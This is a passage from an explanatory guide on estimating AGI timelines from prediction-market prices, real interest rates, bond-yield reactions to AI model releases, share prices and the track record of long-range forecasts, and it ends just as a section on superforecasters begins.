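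Interest also helps less when people would otherwise buy shares. If they expect shares to return 10% a year, their range is still about 24 cents wide. In Maresca's simulations, which offered both shares and a savings rate, interest removed about 83% of the long wait's effect on accuracy. It also raised the proportion of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

### Payouts that are worth less after AGI

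AGI may also change what the winnings from a contract on it are worth, a problem that election contracts mostly lack. An extra dollar may matter little if AI makes most goods very cheap, and if AI causes chaos, the exchange may no longer exist to pay out.

Let m be the value of a dollar after AGI compared with a dollar in a world without it. A trader who buys Yes at price p gains 1 − p if AGI comes, which is worth m(1 − p), and loses p if it doesn't. With belief q, the trader breaks even when

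qm(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so p = qm/(qm + 1 − q).

Below this price the trader buys Yes and above it the trader buys No, so the market price tends towards it. If traders believe there is a 40% chance of AGI and a dollar will be worth half as much afterwards, the price is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Other values of m give very different prices for the same belief:

| Value of a dollar after AGI (m) | Price if traders believe 40% |
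|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% |

The top row covers the case where AGI leaves nobody to collect. A trader who was 99% sure of that outcome would still pay nothing for Yes, so a price near zero would be no reason to think it unlikely. The 0.75 row fits a trader who thinks a quarter of AGI futures leave nobody to collect and that money otherwise keeps its value. The price then equals the chance of AGI among futures in which someone can still be paid, which is 30 ÷ 90.

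Money could also be worth more after AGI. An office worker who expects to lose their job might pay more than 40 cents for Yes as insurance. Someone who expects AI to raise investment returns might also pay more, because they could reinvest the payout at a better rate.

There is no good way to measure m, and traders may not have thought about it much. A commenter on the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional finds it hard to see what anyone would gain, in money or reputation, from having predicted AGI correctly once it exists. The correction also depends on the contract. OpenAI could announce AGI without changing consumer prices, so m is probably close to 1 for the Kalshi contract. A contract on AI taking over all office work would need a much larger correction.

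### Thin trading and fees

By June 2026, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* listed 504 traders and only $9,139 of liquidity for Polymarket's contract. Suppose the price was 12% and a careful researcher concluded that the true chance was 6%. Spending $5,000 on No at 88 cents would earn about $340 on average if the price held, but an order that large would push up the price of No long before it was filled. That is poor pay for weeks of work, so perhaps nobody will correct the mistake.

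Contracts that settle quickly attract much more money. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years for their payoff. Savers have little reason to take their place, because a diversified portfolio of shares grows on average. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, notes that traders' gains come out of other traders' losses and that fees make the total negative.

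It is unclear how much trading a market needs for its price to be credible. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* dismisses Kalshi's early COVID markets as too small to be credible, at an average of $8,000 each. Christiansen (2007) found that small markets were very well calibrated once they had a minimum number of participants, but those markets ran over a single summer. High volume can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reports that some people trade on Polymarket mainly in the hope of qualifying for a free handout of its planned cryptocurrency token.

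The spread is a better guide than volume to how reliable a price is. In early 2026, Octagon AI listed Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 at 48 cents for Yes and 57 for No, a spread of 5 cents. The spread was 1 cent for the contracts ending before 2027 and 2028. Thin trading can leave a price too high or too low, so it is a reason to widen the range around the price rather than shift the estimate in one direction.

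Fees also widen the no-trade range, since a trader must expect to gain more than the fee before buying either side. Traders had paid only $71 in fees on $78,000 of trades in Polymarket's OpenAI contract, so fees there hardly matter. If a platform charged 2 cents per contract, the no-trade range would grow by about 2 cents at each end.

### Platform failure, disputes and who is trading

A trader also has to trust that the exchange will still be there to pay. Polymarket once paid $1.4 million to settle a case with the US regulator over unregistered trading and moved to Panama, according to The New Critic. In August 2026 New York City was investigating both Polymarket and Kalshi, according to Fortune's *Kalshi* page. If traders fear a 1% chance each year of losing their stake this way, the effect is about the same as losing another percentage point of interest. In the four-year example without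 interest on positions, that widens the range by about 3 cents. Gebele and Matthes's discount already includes this risk, so adding it again would count it twice.

Disputes over the outcome can shift a price even when everyone agrees about the facts. Kalshi's staff decide whether an event meets the written rules. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose some of their holding if they vote with the minority. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how that worked when traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. Zelensky appeared in several outfits that might have counted, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No. A market on AGI could face similar disputes, because "AGI" is at least as hard to define as "suit".

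Suppose a trader believes there is a 10% chance of a real announcement and a 10% chance of a dispute that is equally likely to resolve either way. A Yes contract is then worth 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14 cents. The same dispute risk would barely change a price near 50 cents. Kalshi can also split the payout between the two sides if it can't determine the result, which would again favour the cheaper side.

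Traders on play-money sites give up no cash interest, though they can't use mana tied up in a question about 2040 on one that settles sooner. Selection probably matters more. People who trade AGI questions for no money are mostly interested in AI, and they may expect AGI sooner than equally skilled forecasters who aren't. Samotsvety's forecasts were earlier than those of the 2022 superforecasters, though only part of the gap was disagreement. Interested traders may also know more about AI.

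### Proposed repairs

Paying interest on stakes, the correction already in use, compensates traders for waiting but not for money losing its value after AGI. Gebele and Matthes also warn that paying rewards on selected contracts could worsen pricing in the others. Traders can collect 4% with little risk by holding both Yes and No in a rewarded contract, so they may demand a higher return from contracts that pay no reward. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

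Platforms can also release money that a trader can't lose. Suppose a market has a contract for each of eight periods in which AGI might arrive, and a trader buys No on seven of them. At most one of those contracts can lose, so the trader is certain to receive at least $6 of the possible $7. Polymarket lets traders convert some positions of this kind into cash plus a position in whatever is still uncertain. By Gebele and Matthes's formula, a 14.5-cent discount would fall to about 2 cents on each of the seven contracts. Kalshi's *Collateral return* describes a similar scheme. Such schemes help only people who bet against several outcomes at once.

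A loan would help that person. A trader holding No at 80 cents could borrow 60 cents against it and invest the money elsewhere. But if AGI arrived, the contract would be worthless and the trader would still owe 60 cents. A real-money platform would have to charge for that risk, which would bring back much of the cost the loan was meant to remove. A play-money site can lend more generously because it creates its own currency.

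Another approach is to trade on a question that will be settled sooner. More than $14 million had gone into a Kalshi market on whether AI will cause a particular kind of economic shock before July 2028, and the price had risen from about 10% to over 30%. Markets like this get more attention, but someone still has to work out what the result would mean for AGI. Suppose a market gives a 50% chance that AI will pass some test by the end of 2027. The student still has to estimate the chance of AGI before 2030 both if AI passes and if it doesn't. Guesses of 60% and 20% give 40% overall. If the 60% should have been 80%, the overall chance becomes 50%.

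People who expect money to be worthless after AGI can ask to be paid up front. A sceptic gives a believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in four years if AGI hasn't arrived. At 4% interest, the sceptic's $100 would have grown to $117 by then. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI, and so a 90% chance of repayment, they need at least 117 ÷ 0.9, or $130. A believer who puts the chance at 50% would agree to repay up to 117 ÷ 0.5, or $234, so any sum between $130 and $234 suits both. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on similar terms, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

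The believer can spend the money while it is still useful, but the sceptic has to trust them to repay it, and someone who expects the world to end may not be saving for that. These bets therefore tend to be small private agreements between people who know each other, and they don't produce a public price.

### From a quoted price to a range

The student can turn a quoted price into a range in four steps. The example uses Octagon AI's early-2026 quotes for an OpenAI announcement before 2030. The student should replace these with today's quotes.

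1. **Write down what each side costs, including fees.** Yes cost 48 cents and No cost 57. Allowing 2 cents for fees makes that 50 and 59.
2. **Adjust for the wait.** The contract had just under four years to run. After Kalshi's interest, a saver who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up about 2 cents per dollar, so multiply both costs by 1.02. A trader would buy Yes only with a belief above 50 × 1.02 = 51%, and No only with a belief below 100 − 59 × 1.02 = 40%. The quotes therefore fit any belief from 40% to 51%.
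3. **Allow for money changing in value.** The formula for m, turned round, gives q = p/(p + m(1 − p)). An announcement may change little, so try values of m from 0.8 to 1.25. The range widens to 35–57%.
4. **Check the rules and the number of traders.** A likely dispute would pull a very low or very high price towards the middle, but it makes little difference here. If trading is very thin, widen the range again.

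For traders who earn no interest from Kalshi, the same steps give 27–63%. Both ranges cover the probabilities traders could believe without wanting to change the price, and the traders could all be wrong. To use either range to plan an office career, the student would still have to guess how likely AI is to be able to do office work by the time OpenAI announces AGI.

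## Cross-checking against interest rates and share prices

Contracts on AGI have few traders and take a long time to pay out. US government bonds trade in one of the largest markets in the world, pay interest in the meantime, and don't require anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived before investors are paid. If investors expected AI to transform the economy within 30 years, that should affect the interest rate they accept on a 30-year bond today. The rate is therefore a useful check on the forecasts, although it reflects expectations about growth and human survival more than about whether AI can do office work.

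### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

The argument comes from a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economics researchers, who developed it in the academic paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It concerns the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation, and has four steps:

1. People prefer to spread their spending over their lives, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them when they are poor than when they are rich.
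2. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now. So does someone who expects to be dead.
3. If many people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate to get it.
4. Transformative AI would make people much richer or, if it went badly enough wrong, kill them. If investors expected either outcome soon, real rates would be high today.

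The fall in the value of money after AGI, which distorts the price of a contract, is what makes the bond rate informative. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule puts the steps together:

r ≈ ρ + g/σ + d

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and d is the yearly chance of death, which Chow and colleagues count as part of ρ. σ is people's willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. People with a low σ want steady spending, so they will postpone spending only if the interest rate is high.

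Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. With growth of 1% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%, close to the level in rich countries when the paper came out. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises growth above 30% a year. Growth of 30% would give a rate of 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but humanity had a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 12%.

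Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30% gives a real interest rate of 16%, while real rates in the forum post's historical data never exceeded 5%.

Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. The paper allows for this by subtracting the variance of growth divided by 2σ². If people expect growth of 5% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the variance is 0.04. With σ at 1, that lowers the rate from 6% to 4%. News about AI that raises expected growth can therefore lower interest rates if it also makes the future much harder to predict.

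### The historical evidence

Chow and colleagues measure real rates with the yields on bonds whose payments rise with inflation. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and keeps it until repayment, and for these bonds it is already a real rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be higher when these yields were higher. The data start between 1985 and 1999, depending on the country, so they cover few periods of that length that don't overlap. For example, growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011 share nine years.

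The academic paper adds stronger tests. It compares changes in real rates with changes in the growth that professional forecasters expect, using surveys covering 89 countries. It also looks at surges in valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. Both tests link higher expected growth to higher long-term rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), a later version of the paper, repeats this conclusion. Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link, but many used short-term rates or estimated expected inflation from past inflation.

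None of these countries grew at close to 30% a year over a decade, so the prediction for transformative AI relies on the theory holding far outside the range of the data.

The evidence on extinction risk is more indirect. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how it affects interest rates, so they looked at how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A dying person may still save for their children, so individual cases could understate the effect of a threat to everyone.

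When Chow and colleagues wrote the forum post, long-term real rates were low. The US 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. They concluded that investors did not think transformative AI was highly likely within 30 to 50 years and were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within 10. If the investors were wrong, they were making an enormous mistake that others could profit from.

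### How much a low rate rules out

Someone who thinks transformation is only possible, or far off, needs a smaller rise in the rate. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, consider the extreme case in which money stops mattering to its owner, through either extinction or unlimited abundance. A bond then has value only if the borrower repays it before that happens. Let r₀ be the real rate without AI, h the length of the loan in years and p the chance that money stops mattering before repayment. Other things being equal, their formula gives

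1 + r = (1 + r₀) ÷ (1 − p)^(1/h).

If r₀ is 2%, the rates are:

| Chance that money stops mattering before repayment | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 28.4% | 10.1% |

If lenders see a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive before a loan is repaid and make the repayment useless to them, they need to be promised twice as much. Doubling the repayment adds about 7 percentage points to the annual interest rate on a 10-year loan but only about 2.3 points on a 30-year loan. A 30-year rate can therefore look ordinary even when investors think transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving before repayment.

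The length of the loan also has to match the period of the forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving in the next 20 years. But a one-year loan covers only one of those years, so its rate reflects little about the other 19. The 30-year rate of 1.6% that the paper also reports is much better evidence.

On 31 March 2026 the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%. Basil Halperin, in an interview recorded that day for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. If r₀ is 2%, this rate implies about a 20% chance that money stops mattering by 2056. If r₀ is still at the 2022 average of 0.7%, meaning AI caused the whole rise since then, the chance is about 45%. If AI caused none of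 the rise, the chance is zero. Nobody can observe r₀, so the 30-year rate alone can't narrow this range much.

The expert panel's estimate of about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is easily consistent with a rate of 2.75%, especially since AGI could arrive without making money worthless. That rate is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that AI has an even chance of making money worthless within ten years, which would push the 10-year rate to about 8% even with r₀ at 0.7%. To repeat the check in December, the student can look up the current 10-year and 30-year real yields, which the US Treasury publishes every working day.

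### Could traders correct a wrong rate?

A low rate is evidence about AI only if someone would notice it was too low and trade on it. An investor who expects transformation in 2034 might not be able to profit in time. They could bet on rising rates by borrowing a long-term bond, selling it and buying it back later for less. At a real rate of 2.75%, a promise to pay one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years costs about 44 cents. If the rate jumped to 5%, the price would fall to about 23 cents.

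The investor profits when other investors change their minds, which could be years before transformation. If they did so in 2029, the investor would have five years to spend the money. If they waited until AI had visibly transformed the economy, the profit would come too late, and the investor would have paid for the bet every year until then.

Chow and colleagues suggest that such people could also borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, for example on AI safety. That makes sense even if other investors never change their minds. But it works best for a wealthy philanthropist, because a student can't borrow at the US government's rate. Many people with good credit would have to borrow on a large scale before their borrowing affected the price of government bonds.

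There may also be too few informed traders. Most people who trade government bonds study inflation and central banks, and an AI researcher with strong views and modest savings can't move such a large market. In reply, Chow and colleagues estimate that if the rate is wrong, at least $1 trillion of profit is available in US government bonds alone. That should be enough to persuade large funds to hire people who understand AI. The academic paper adds that ordinary households don't need to think about AI, as long as professional traders do.

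Halperin gives a recent example of investors paying attention. In February 2026 Citrini published a widely read essay about AI causing mass white-collar layoffs by 2028, and share prices reportedly fell in response, though the evidence for a link is mostly timing. The episode also gives the sceptics some support, because an essay with no new data could move prices only if many traders hadn't already thought through what it described.

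Interest rates also depend on ageing populations, longer retirements and slower population growth, which all affect how much people save. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise of around 3.5 percentage points in long-term rates since the pandemic. AI companies' own borrowing, such as Meta's sale of about $27 billion of bonds, probably adds something too. Chow and colleagues answer that growth of 30% would outweigh all of these effects, and at σ = 1 it would add about 28 percentage points to rates.

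That answer works only for extreme scenarios. Halperin concedes that growth of 5% a year, which would be astonishing for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI could transform many occupations without pushing growth above 5%, so low interest rates offer little reassurance to a student planning an office career.

Money might also keep its value in a much richer world. AI could create goods that people badly want and can't buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, so people would still have a reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that rates could stay low because of new goods, or because people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. In both cases, a real fear of extinction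 would still raise rates.

### Saving for a share of the AI economy

The argument so far assumes that AI either benefits everyone or kills everyone. The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models in which some people fare better than others, and they give opposite predictions for interest rates.

The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), supposes that AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on the ratio of its capital that day to the average, raised to a power λ. At λ = 0 every household gets the same share. A household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour at λ = 1 and about 21% more at λ = 2.

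Households therefore save partly to secure a larger share of AI labour before AI arrives. They can't all succeed, because the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so everyone spends less than they would like without getting ahead of other households.

In this model, more saving doesn't lower interest rates as it usually would, because only capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour. If a dollar of capital earns 3 cents a year and the claim is worth another 9 cents, nobody would lend that dollar for less than about 12%. Maresca finds one-year rates of 10–16% when λ is 1, growth after AI arrives is 30%, and arrival dates come from Metaculus or the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Without the competition for AI labour, these rates would be about 3%.

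Actual rates are far below 10%. If this model is right, investors either expect AI much later than Metaculus users did or don't think today's wealth will determine who owns the AI. The second is quite plausible, since governments could tax AI profits heavily or share them out.

Maresca's later model gives almost the opposite result. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe loans falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

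The difference comes from who buys safe bonds. If AI makes shareholders rich and workers poor, workers have reason to save, and those who own few shares will put much of their savings into safe assets. The student is in roughly this position, with future wages to lose and few investments. The economy grows quickly, but the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they accept a low interest rate.

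Chow and colleagues had already considered inequality and thought its effect was limited. They argued that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth would have to benefit almost everyone. Maresca's growth rate of 11% is much lower, so some people could more easily end up worse off. Maresca's model means that a low interest rate no longer rules out the possibility that investors expect AGI, but the model doesn't show that they do.

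### How bond yields moved around AI releases

Economists can also test how yields respond to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares yields over the 30 trading days before and after each release, then repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side.

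Bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline was a little over 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after a release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't explain the whole change. Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the model.

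A lot of other news moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and checked how often they showed a change as large. For the shorter window, the result was unlikely to be chance, even after a correction for testing many bonds. For the longer window, the corrected probability of a change that large arising by chance was about 13%, too high for most economists to rule out chance.

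They then divided the releases using the median date on Metaculus's general AI question. The date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where it was significant in both windows. Leaving out any one, two or three releases didn't reverse the pattern, though leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

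This is evidence against the view that bond traders ignore AI. But yields fell, and under the basic argument good news about AI progress should raise them. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall could mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It could also mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance, each time AI improved faster than expected.

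Their 2025 version found a fall of more than 0.12 points around 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, and suggested that the models had made investors more pessimistic about growth. The 2026 version gives more weight to other explanations. One is Maresca's account, in which shareholders gain while bond buyers lose. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain, which increases the supply of money to lend. Faster growth could also improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

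None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise when Metaculus users moved their date later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news. They cite a separate Metaculus question, where the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the other 17.

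*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) makes the pattern look less secure by adding models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for open ones. Across all the releases, the change was roughly zero.

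Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, the split that mattered most in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The two studies use different sets of models, and neither has much data. If the difference between open and closed releases is real, investors may care more about who profits from AI than about how soon it arrives. A closed model brings money to one company, while an open one lets thousands of firms build their own products, and those firms may need to borrow. The difference could also be a coincidence of timing.

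For estimating when AGI will arrive, the direction of these movements matters more than their size. If good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield could mean that investors expect either little or a lot from AI. The limits in the table hold only if the basic argument is right about which way AI news moves yields.

### Capital spending and share prices in late 2026

Companies are spending on AI as if they expect very large revenues. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected this to roughly double in 2026. By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending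 spree*. Those four plans total up to $740 billion.

Wachter and Wachter argue that spending on this scale implies high expected economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. The spending is some of the best evidence that people with money at stake expect AI to matter a great deal. But a company can recover the cost of a data centre by selling coding tools to people who keep their jobs. It may also build one because it fears losing customers to a competitor that does. Halperin thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s is plausible, in which AI companies are very profitable and growth surges but stays far below 30% a year.

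Share prices are high as well. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. According to Fortune, the shares fell below their $83 offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. Investors' expected dates for AGI are unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

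A share price reflects all the profits that investors expect, with later profits counting for less. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and investors want a return of 10% a year. Each row below gives a stream of constant yearly profits that would justify this value:

| When yearly profits start | Profit needed each year from then on |
|---|---|
| In 1 year | $200 billion |
| In 6 years | $322 billion |
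| In 11 years | $519 billion |

The price is the same in every row, so it can't show which row investors have in mind. They could also be weighing a small chance of enormous profits against a large chance of modest ones. Andrews and Farboodi note in the first version of their paper that an AI company could become very profitable by doing work slightly more cheaply than people, with little effect on economic growth.

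AGI would not necessarily raise share prices. Competitors could drive down an AI company's profits, a government could seize them, or AGI could kill the investors, making their shares worthless to them. Even if AGI went well, higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today. Suppose impatience is 1%, σ is 0.5 and dividends grow as fast as the economy. Under the Ramsey rule, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 5%, and growth of 30% gives 61%. If nothing else changed, a share would be worth about 33 times its yearly dividend at 2% growth and about 3 times at 30% growth.

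Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their job, just as an office worker might buy a contract on AGI. Chen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, describes realising that technology shares could partly make up for a lost job. If enough people did this, AI shares would become more expensive without anyone thinking AGI was more likely or closer.

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 index of large US companies and at the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the main AI companies use. Apart from short periods early in the window, neither moved much more around the releases than around random dates, even when Metaculus users moved their AGI forecast earlier.

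## Checking how accurate long-range forecasts have been

Bond yields and share prices show roughly what investors believe about AI, and published forecasts show what other people believe. The student also needs to know how often beliefs about distant events turn out to be right. The student needs a forecast two years ahead for the degree and at least thirty years ahead for the choice of profession, but most forecasts that have been scored for accuracy looked less than a year ahead.

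### Market prices by time to settlement

Page and Clemen tested their theory about tied-up money on 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. These covered sport, politics and events such as the Academy Awards, and produced about 513,000 trades. For each price from 1 to 99 cents, they estimated how often the event happened. A US presidential election had tens of thousands of trades across several linked markets and could have dominated the results, so they treated linked markets as one group and drew only ten trades from each of the 597 groups.

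Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15% of the time and those at 80 cents about 87%, so prices were too close to 50%. This bias was larger when more than 100 days remained. It was also much larger in politics, where 20-cent contracts paid out 11% of the time and 80-cent contracts 93%. Prices in other markets were only slightly off. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, and this didn't remove the bias.

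The longest of these markets ran for 649 days, and the average was about 205 days. Page and Clemen's results therefore show prices becoming less reliable over several months, but they include no contract with three years to run, such as Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030.

A newer test has far more trades but doesn't separate the long waits. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and fits this equation:

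log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Le models the log-odds of an event as a + b times the log-odds implied by its market price, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match how often events happen. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 when more than a month remains. The subject matters as much as the time remaining. Beyond a month, b is 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. None of Le's six categories is for technology.

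With a set to 0, this is what the equation does to the spring prices for an OpenAI announcement:

| Deadline | Quoted price | Corrected with b = 1.32 | Corrected with b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 20% | 14% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 42% | 40% |

This correction replaces the earlier one for tied-up money, because b measures the whole drift, whatever causes it. The student can't know which b suits a contract about AI, but the choice hardly affects a price near 50%. Le's longest category, "one month or more", covers both a contract with five weeks left and one with three years left. Kalshi's trades in the sample begin in July 2021, so none was made more than four and a half years before settlement.

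It is uncertain even whether very cheap contracts are priced too high or too low. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studies 588 million trades on Polymarket. Buying every contract priced below 10 cents and holding it to the end would have lost about 19 cents per dollar, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. Counting every contract equally gives a loss of 6 cents, but the same purchases gain 4 cents if all the contracts on one event, such as the candidates in an election, count as a single case. Technology contracts attracted only about 1% of the money, and their result also depends on the method.

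Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on cheap contracts were no smaller in markets where Polymarket releases money that traders can't lose. So the cost of tying up money probably only partly explains the high prices on unlikely events.

### Five-year forecasts on hobbyist sites

Rethink Priorities looked at 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, and at 798 settled questions on Metaculus. Only 1,369 of the PredictionBook forecasts, about 3%, were made more than five years ahead.

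On both sites, events happened less often than people had predicted, and the gap was larger for questions that took longer to settle. A simple correction fitted to PredictionBook forecasts looking more than five years ahead multiplies the forecast by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points, which turns 50% into 32%. Rethink Priorities warns against relying on these figures. One likely cause of the gap is that people tend to write questions about whether something striking will happen, and over five or ten years a plausible story can seem more likely than it is. Questions about AGI have this form, so the record is a reason to suspect that forecast AGI dates are too early.

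Long-range forecasts on PredictionBook have scored better on average than short-range ones, probably because they were about easier questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average was 0.162 for forecasts looking less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those looking more than five years ahead. When the blogger niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made later were generally more accurate.

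### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence on longer periods comes from an old side project. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that political specialists made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters judged whether each of about 20 countries or groups would declare that it had nuclear weapons and, in 1997, also whether particular borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the topic and the rest well-educated generalists.

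| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' false alarms, as a share of forecasts above 50% | 23% | 24% |
| Generalists' false alarms, as a share of forecasts above 50% | 45% | 27% |

Specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons, giving higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test a bomb and raising fewer false alarms. They had no advantage on borders, where everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as the forecasts extended further into the future. Both groups still did better on borders than someone who knew only how often borders would change overall.

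These results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but they support little more. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and they attribute any skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only four of the forecasters in 1988 were nuclear specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%. 65% of their answers were zero.

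Forecasting AGI resembles forecasting nuclear weapons programmes in some ways. Weapons programmes need reactors and enrichment plants, and AI companies need data centres and publish test scores, all of which specialists can track. But several countries had already built a bomb by 1988, while nobody has yet built AGI by the stricter definitions.

A third question from 1997 may be a closer match, because it concerned something with almost no precedent. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. People who doubt that AGI is near are in a similar position, because their record improves with every year that passes without it, but its arrival could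 reverse the ranking.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that people raise their probabilities too slowly as the period gets longer. At a constant risk, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower probabilities for longer periods than this formula implies. The expert panel's AGI figures don't show this fault. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance by 2039 would grow to about 33% by 2050, and the panel gave 40%.

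Averaging many people's answers helped most for 25-year forecasts, where much of the disagreement seems to have been random error. That is a reason to prefer a panel's average to any one member's forecast, although averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

### Why superforecasters' records are short

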